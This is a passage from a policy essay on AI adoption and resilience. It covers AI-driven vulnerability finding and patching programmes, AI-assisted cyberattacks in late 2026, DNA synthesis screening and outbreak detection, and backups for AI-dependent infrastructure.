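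Still, his main recommendation does not depend on the 5 percent. He found that the American and Chinese strategies both include measures against AI risk, but neither treats managing that risk as a source of national advantage. Many of the measures he suggests are cheap. For example, a company could limit how many orders an AI purchasing agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake results in a few unwanted parts rather than thousands.

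### Dependence on AI and the right to refuse it

Fast adoption can leave an organisation unable to work without AI. If a firm redesigns its work around an AI system and lets other skills lapse, it has no alternative when the system fails or the supplier raises its price. Jackson recommends keeping manual methods available, even though they cost money and are less efficient, and he gives the same advice for power and water systems.

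Competition makes it hard for firms to keep manual backups, because a firm that drops its backup can undercut one that doesn't. Drawing on earlier work on terrorism, Jackson notes that a company may also not bother to protect itself if it expects to suffer from its neighbours' failures anyway. Advice alone may therefore not be enough, and governments or insurers might have to require backups where a failure would harm other people.

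Some critics object to the goal of adoption itself. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters argues that calling AI normal still makes its spread sound like inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American factories after the Second World War. Watters sees the choice to use AI as a question of power and holds that people are free to refuse it.

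Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that nothing about AI's spread is inevitable, since their essay explicitly rejects technological determinism. But they write much more about removing obstacles to AI than about when a school or employer should decline to use it.

Schools have begun to make that decision. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. China is moving the other way, with a national plan for AI in education that follows from AI Plus (CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, 2026).

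A temporary ban probably does little harm while schools are still working out when AI helps children learn, as long as they keep running trials and relax the ban if the results are good. It also need not weaken the broad engineering skills that Ding considers essential, since a twelve-year-old can learn mathematics and programming without a chatbot.

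## Putting AI in the hands of cyber defenders

Cyber defenders have a stronger claim to early use of AI than most workers, because a flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it. In 2026, AI companies gave thousands of defenders access to models that are very good at finding such flaws. The models found flaws much faster than people could fix them, and by autumn attackers were using AI heavily too.

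### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw stays dangerous until defenders have found it, confirmed that it is real, reported it to the software's maintainers, written and released a fix, and installed that fix on every affected machine.

AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. The internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

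Confirming a flaw still takes a lot of human work. A specialist has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. AI models tend to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

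The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, have had particular trouble with this. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed flaws that Mythos had found, and confirmed only one, of low severity. The project later judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe security flaws. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), since late October the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many.

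AI can also draft fixes, but maintainers have to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

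Installing the fix is often the slowest step, and it is the step AI helps with least. A hospital may need to test an update with its other equipment, then wait until it can take a scanner out of use.

Researchers have usually given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software used in critical infrastructure. A short deadline protects users if it makes the maintainer work faster, but if the maintainer is already overloaded, publication may alert attackers to a flaw that nobody has fixed.

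### Fixes in Anthropic's public ledger

The best public data on the whole chain come from Anthropic. Besides giving Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, the company scans open-source software itself and pays six security firms to check what its models find. The table shows the counts Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
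| A security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after such a review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report without one | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the findings. They confirmed 94 percent of those, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity. Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the 5,087 findings it had reported.

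The security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a fix rate of 4 percent, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the higher figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The higher figure is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

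VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But by Anthropic's broader measure, fixes rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports with no known fix. It could take much less time, since many of the reports were only weeks old and some are false alarms. Even so, Anthropic is adding findings far faster than maintainers can fix them.

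VulnCheck also misreads the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of the company's own, so the jump is not a sign, as VulnCheck takes it to be, that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them is better evidence that waiting has drawbacks. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Anthropic does in the success of its models.

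In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about the lack of detail and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had a fix. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that when it later releases the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't altered them. Until then, they can see how severe Claude or a security firm judged a reported flaw to be, but they can't check that judgement.

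### Companies that fix their own code

The ledger excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, where the results look much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to persuade volunteers.

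Microsoft, the largest example, fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. That was more than twice as many as open-source maintainers had fixed in Anthropic's whole programme. Microsoft has paid security teams, controls its own release schedule and can send updates directly to most of its users, although organisations often delay installing them.

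Open-source projects can fix more flaws if they get help with fixes as well as reports. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check findings and prepare tested fixes for maintainers to approve. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects, with 661 fixes written and 458 accepted. Maintainers therefore accepted fixes for about a quarter of the findings, twice the rate at which they have fixed the flaws Anthropic reported. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI works with far fewer projects and may have chosen ones ready to cooperate. Still, a tested fix probably helps a maintainer with little time more than another report does.

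### Who gets access and on what terms

In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. The new organisations are in more than 15 countries and work in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

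OpenAI's Daybreak reached many more organisations than Glasswing first did. Its two main levels are Daybreak Blue, which lets defenders use OpenAI's ordinary models for common security work, and Daybreak Red, which gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as rejecting the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI still decides who may use its strongest tools.

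Both companies have since turned to defenders with less money. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It is giving priority to groups including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and charities. The programme will probably cost OpenAI less than $1 billion, because much of the support is access to its own products. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new programme sends engineers to work with the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

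Anthropic also offers open-source projects free, regular scans. Participating projects get the results sooner because they don't wait for human review, but they have to weed out false alarms themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The service therefore does little for the most overloaded maintainers, who first need more people to handle the reports they already have.

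These programmes are voluntary, and either company could change the terms or end them. The Institute for Progress wants public efforts as well. Its proposal, Operation Patchlight, would use advanced AI to find and fix flaws in critical systems before attackers find them. A government programme could include systems that matter to the public but bring an AI company little business. It would face the same shortage of people to check and install fixes, so it would need to pay for that work as well as access to models.

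The institute's other proposal, The Great Refactor, is meant to remove a whole class of flaws called memory errors. Much important open-source software is written in older programming languages such as C, in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, and AI could translate old programs into them far more cheaply than human programmers could. The benefit could be large, since Anthropic labels about two thirds of the roughly 95 flaws with public identification numbers on its dashboard as memory errors.

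A translation would also spare maintainers from fixing memory errors one at a time. But somebody would have to check that the new program behaves like the old one, maintainers would have to be willing to work in the new language, and users would have to install the new program. The Great Refactor is therefore a slow defence that would do little about attacks in the next few months.

Fist and colleagues, also at the institute, suggest a larger role for the National Security Agency, which handles US electronic intelligence. They want it to help make commercial products more secure and to build systems that companies could use to track AI-driven attacks together.

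### Earlier tools for finding flaws

Kapoor and Narayanan cite history as a reason to expect AI to benefit defenders. For years, security researchers have used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and record what makes it crash. Other tools work out mathematically which inputs would reach each part of a program. Both kinds find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them for free.

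In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools became mainly defensive without any need for government restrictions. Defenders could use them as easily as attackers could, had better access to the systems they were testing, and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

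The argument applies well to finding flaws in one's own code. Mozilla can scan a new version of Firefox before releasing it, and an attacker can't exploit a flaw that never reached users. Different models increasingly find the same flaws, which also helps defenders who act quickly, because a fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found.

The precedent of fuzzers applies less well to AI agents that can run an attack themselves. A fuzzer finds a crash, and turning that crash into a successful break-in used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Few people had the skill, so a free fuzzer did not enable everyone to attack. An agent can also do much of that skilled work, at any hour and against many targets at once.

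Defenders' better access also mostly helps those who write software, and helps those who only use it less. A school that runs a commercial records system usually cannot inspect or change the code, however good its AI model is, so it has to wait for the supplier to fix any flaws.

Kapoor and Narayanan moved some way towards this view in September 2026. They now think AI agents might plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, and that the evidence, though inconclusive, is enough to justify urgent action. They consider cyberattacks unusual among AI risks because agents can carry them out on their own.

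### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used cheap open models, or closed ones through illicitly resold access. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, a CyberScoop article from that month, the centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

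Figures from Japan give a rough idea of how large the increase might be. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by intruders in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the regulator's count does not separate these from other breaches, and part of the rise could come from victims noticing or reporting more of them.

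On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The timing fits the spread of capable open models at the end of August but does not prove that those models caused the rise in such campaigns.

Tests show that the most advanced models can now do considerably more than the attackers seen so far. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated networks, which was small and weakly defended. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network's designers had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

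AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and, as in its earlier tests, without active defenders. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Real attacks would therefore be harder, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was just $168 per run, so an attacker who obtained such a model could afford to fail many times.

The low price helps defenders too. A small company could pay $168 to have a model test its network, far less than a human team would charge. It would then need someone to understand the results and fix the problems, and many small organisations have nobody who can do that.

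The number of exploited flaws is another way to measure the balance. By mid-November, organisations that track software flaws had recorded over 100,000 in 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The number of exploited flaws has therefore also doubled, to about 1,400 this year.

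VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws discovered by Anthropic's models and found that attackers had exploited only two. These figures don't show whether the flaws were not very useful to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or whether reporting them privately gave maintainers enough time to fix them.

### Hospitals, schools and small agencies

Kapoor and Narayanan expected schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and the events of the autumn support their prediction. These organisations mostly run software that others wrote. They have few security staff, and some depend on old equipment whose makers no longer supply updates. A programme that helps Microsoft or Mozilla fix flaws protects these organisations only after they install the updates.

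Simple protections would reach defenders soonest. The NCSC's finding about good practice implies that most victims could have protected themselves without an advanced AI model, using measures such as a second proof of identity at login, prompt updates, and records that help staff notice an intruder. Anthropic gives similar advice because these measures improve security even if a particular fix arrives late. They cost little compared with replacing a hospital's computer systems, but someone still has to set them up and maintain them.

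Shared services could supply some of the missing staff. In September, OpenAI began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps thousands of American public bodies share warnings and respond to attacks. The pilot offers access to Daybreak, training and direct help, starting with a small group of public-sector and water-system defenders. MS-ISAC's members include public hospitals and schools, but a school would benefit only if MS-ISAC extended the help to its wider membership and someone kept paying for it after OpenAI's six months of subsidies.

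Small organisations can also get AI through products they already buy. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that OpenAI has been building its models into security companies' products. A clinic that pays a firm to watch its network could then benefit without learning to use a new tool. AI can help defenders stop attacks as well as find flaws. At one bank in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

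Kapoor and Narayanan would go further and have experts use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They would also pay people to report flaws in these systems, as technology companies already do for their own products. Any such scheme should also fund repairs, or small organisations will get more reports than they can handle, as curl does.

The evidence so far suggests that AI favours defenders where a well-staffed company controls both its code and its updates. Elsewhere it has favoured attackers, at least since September, because they can use a new model immediately while most defenders wait for someone to write, test or install a fix. Either advantage may not last. Software makers may release code with far fewer flaws once they routinely scan it with AI, but hospitals and schools will keep running older software for years. Whether attackers keep the advantage there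 depends more on whether someone has the time and money to install fixes than on access to the newest model.

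## Defences against biological attack

A hacker needs only a computer, but someone attacking with a disease needs biological materials, laboratory equipment and enough hands-on skill to complete a long procedure. On the normal-technology view, defenders can therefore intervene at several points without controlling AI. A company that refuses to sell a dangerous stretch of DNA stops the buyer whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. If an attack happens anyway, masks and clean air protect people no matter who made the virus.

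No single defence is reliable, so specialists recommend several layers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers prevention, detection, tracing the attacker, and response. The title reflects the hope that people will be less inclined to attack a country that can withstand it.

### How much AI helps novices

This view assumes that AI advice cannot easily replace laboratory skill. The largest public test of that assumption is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the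 internet, while the rest could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

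So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but not against a modest one. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

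Newer models help novices more, at least with digital tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital biosecurity-related tasks. This doesn't show that they would do four times as well in a laboratory.

AI companies' own assessments differ. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either its new Beam model or Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. But the trial had few participants, one of them an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence that the models are safe. Anthropic is more cautious. In its September system card, it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having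 reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Laboratory skill was a real barrier in 2025 and probably still is, but governments would be unwise to assume the barrier will stay as high.

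### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers can screen these orders by comparing each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. For IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the institute and its partners assessed more than 200 other points at which to interrupt the making of a biological weapon, and found none as promising as screening. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's intentions than an order for a pipette does.

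Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but many others screen badly or not at all. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so suppliers see little benefit in paying for checks that their competitors skip.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a weaker framework from 2024 with a DNA screening policy that carries penalties. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan for the security non-profit NTI, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least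 eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main weakness of the new US rules on synthetic DNA is that they do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes another weakness, pointed out by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The rules apply to new benchtop machines, but laboratories already own many older ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but do not have to. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

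Congress could extend screening to every supplier. A bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would cover all companies that sell to American customers and subject them to audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Unusually, the affected industry supports mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American companies that make DNA and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Congress had not passed a law by mid-November. NTI wants it to merge the House and Senate bills and enact the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

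Even a strict American law would cover only part of the world market. IFP's modelling suggests that screening achieves almost nothing if only a few suppliers do it, that the benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen, and that 80 percent is a sensible target for 2030. About 25 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. If all three required screening and every company complied, coverage would reach 69 percent, so reaching 80 percent would also require voluntary screening or laws elsewhere.

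The EU, Britain and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP found at least one German company that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

IFP argues that screening by only some suppliers can deter attackers who cannot tell which ones screen. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, since thieves didn't know which cars to avoid. The new American policy may weaken this effect, because researchers with federal grants need to know which suppliers are certified.

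Cost is not a serious obstacle to screening. Software for checking sequences is cheap or free, and one study found that AI reduced the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

### Detecting an outbreak early

If someone releases a pathogen, health authorities need to notice it before it spreads widely. Standard laboratory tests look for particular known pathogens and can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can find a virus that nobody was looking for.

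The United States already collects suitable samples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes voluntary nasal swabs from arriving travellers and tests wastewater from aircraft, as described in ASTHO's *Inside Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance*. This programme cost more than $60.3 million between 2021 and May 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). A separate network monitors sewage from areas where more than 100 million people live. But the CDC mostly funds tests for known pathogens.

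IFP proposes spending $80 million a year on metagenomic sequencing:

- $44 million would pay for swabs from travellers at 20 airports, which should reveal a new respiratory virus before it has infected 0.015 percent of air travellers, or 150 in every million.
- $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, which should reveal a new pathogen before it has infected 400 travellers in every million.
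- $26 million would pay for sequencing samples from patients with respiratory illness who test negative for known viruses.

IFP thinks the CDC could build the system in two to three years. It would give weeks of warning at most. If infections doubled every four days, a virus would take about 24 days to go from 0.015 percent of travellers to 1 percent. That is enough time to hand out masks but far too little to develop a vaccine.

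Funding is one weak point. Sewage monitoring received over $500 million in pandemic relief between 2021 and 2024 but has no regular budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. In a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology, health organisations asked Congress for at least $120 million for 2027.

The other weak point is the response to an alarm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines sewage samples from three large cities containing an unfamiliar relative of influenza. Officials would have to decide whether to warn the public or order closures before they knew if the virus made people ill. The center warns that the technology could become "an expensive data generator" without agreed procedures and trained staff.

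### Masks, medicines and clean air

Protective equipment is the fastest physical defence if someone has bought it beforehand. Fist and colleagues want Congress to steadily fund the Strategic National Stockpile, the United States' reserve of medical supplies, so that it holds enough respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) and medicines for the first day of a pandemic. Respirators work even against a virus that no laboratory has identified. But stocks expire, and politicians find it easy to cut spending on equipment that sits unused for years.

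Vaccines and drugs give more lasting protection but take longer. In the covid-19 pandemic, the first authorised vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies. Fist and colleagues suggest paying manufacturers to keep factories staffed and ready, so they can switch quickly to a new product. They also want the government to promise in advance to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, since companies have little reason to develop a drug for a disease that may never appear. Toner also suggests research on a universal flu vaccine. Faster manufacturing would remove only some of the delay, because regulators would still need evidence that a product was safe, and people would have to be willing to take it.

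Cleaner indoor air could slow an outbreak without people having to change their behaviour. Ventilation and filters already do some of this. Two newer methods are far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs, and glycol vapours, which do the same chemically. Both still need large trials, which Fist and colleagues want the health department to fund. If the results are good, the next steps would be to update ASHRAE Standard 241, an American engineering standard for limiting airborne infection in buildings, and to help owners pay for the equipment. This is probably the slowest layer of defence to put in place, because a vast number of schools, offices and shops would need equipment, and their owners would pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

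### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Fist and colleagues support all these measures but also explain why biology may favour the attacker. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, and AI can supply more of both as it improves. Defenders mostly lack factories, supplies and suitable buildings, and AI does much less to speed up their production. In cybersecurity, the model that finds a flaw can at least draft the repair, but a model that designs a vaccine cannot manufacture a billion doses. Biological attacks are also cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences.

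Part of the reply is that this asymmetry matters most once an attack has begun. Masks, air cleaning and metagenomic sequencing work without knowledge of the specific pathogen, so a country can have them in place years before an attack, and an attacker who uses AI to work faster gains little against a building that already cleans its air.

Screening is also an exception to the asymmetry. It needs software, staff and rules but no new factories, and AI makes it cheaper. It also limits access to a material that the attacker cannot get from a chatbot. IFP therefore regards it as a way to gain time for slower defences. AI may eventually help people disguise dangerous sequences, but IFP considers this less urgent than the problem of suppliers that do not screen at all.

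Most of these defences would also help in a natural pandemic. For this reason, Gronvall, who sees DNA screening as only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. A government can justify this spending even if it doubts that AI will ever help a terrorist.

The reply works only if governments build the defences in time, and so far they are late. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, well into what Toner regards as the buffer for known pathogens. Open models have trailed closed models in hacking by about five months. If the lag is the same in biology, they will match Opus 5.5 around February 2027, eight months before the American policy takes full effect. The lag in biology could be quite different, and reaching Anthropic's threshold does not mean that a novice could carry out an attack.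 But the detection system would take two or three years even if Congress funded it now.

The case for restricting some AI capabilities is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, supports both resilience and limits on capabilities that favour attackers, and warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". Fist and colleagues propose that American health and standards agencies test controls on the small part of pathogen data that is most open to misuse, while leaving the rest of biology open to researchers.

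## Keeping infrastructure and public institutions working

Faster software fixes and DNA screening stop some attacks before they do harm. Other attacks will succeed, and some AI systems will fail without being attacked. The damage then depends on whether water companies, hospitals, newspapers and election offices can keep operating.

### How infrastructure and AI come to depend on each other

AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It runs in data centres, which themselves need power, water and communication lines. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) warns that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

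Suppose a grid operator relies on an AI model in a distant data centre to balance supply and demand. If a power cut shuts down the data centre, the operator loses the model when it is most useful, which may prolong the power cut. Experienced staff can break this loop by running the grid themselves. But Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

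Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. They want governments and companies to apply established practices for bringing risky technology into critical systems, and to do so now, because changes will cost far more once AI is built into everything. They think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the expense.

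The think tank CSET distinguishes AI that fails inside a utility from AI that attackers use against one. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, concentrates on the attackers and draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The group reports that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start pumps. Its 18 recommendations include better basic security and AI tools for the people who defend this equipment. AI can also help operators plan. The Energy Department uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

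The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its security. The designation would give AI companies access to federal help, but SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that data centre failures could put vital national functions at risk. The designation might protect data centres, but it would not provide small water companies with staff who can work the pumps by hand.

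### One failure at a water company

An invented example shows how much the precautions matter. A water company supplies 100,000 people, and an AI system from an outside supplier controls its pumps. One night the data centre that runs the system breaks down, and the pumps stop. Repairs to the data centre take 48 hours, but the company's tanks hold only 12 hours of water. If the company needs R hours to restart the pumps, the taps are dry for

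max(0, R − 12) hours

| Precaution | Hours to restart the pumps | Hours without water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 36 |
| Manual controls that staff have never practised using | 16 | 4 |
| Manual controls, with regular practice | 2 | 0 |
| A second supplier, with no rehearsal of the switch | 20 | 8 |
| A second supplier, with a rehearsed switch | 6 | 0 |
| A second supplier that uses the same data centre | 48 | 36 |

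In this example, either backup is enough to keep the water running, but only if staff have rehearsed using it. The last row shows why a company should ask where its suppliers' systems run, since contracts with two suppliers offer little protection if both depend on the same building.

Manual controls suit short failures, because few companies have enough staff to run pumps by hand for months. A second AI supplier matters more if the first goes bankrupt or a government restricts its model, as the United States did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

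A less obvious failure could be worse. If the AI system kept the pumps running but added too little chlorine, nobody would switch to the backup until someone noticed. The company would therefore also need sensors that do not depend on the AI system.

Jackson's point that competition tempts companies to drop their backups applies less to water companies, because they usually have no local competitors. A regulator that sets prices could require a water company to have manual controls and let it recover the cost from its customers.

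### Proposals for jobs, the press and elections

While Narayanan and Kapoor look to governments for worker training, safety nets and a tax to fund journalism, private funders have started smaller efforts. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, including local news organisations. The grantees may spend the money as they like and need not use AI. OpenAI itself is funding 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, described in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Semafor, the projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Humanity AI (2026) is offering $10 million for community projects on education, work and culture.

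Researchers can judge worker training by comparing the later earnings of people who received it with those of similar people who did not. A tax that pays for reporters is also fairly easy to judge, because researchers can count the reporters it funds. It is much harder to tell whether a grant to a local newspaper protects it from AI in particular, because local papers were losing readers and advertising long before chatbots existed.

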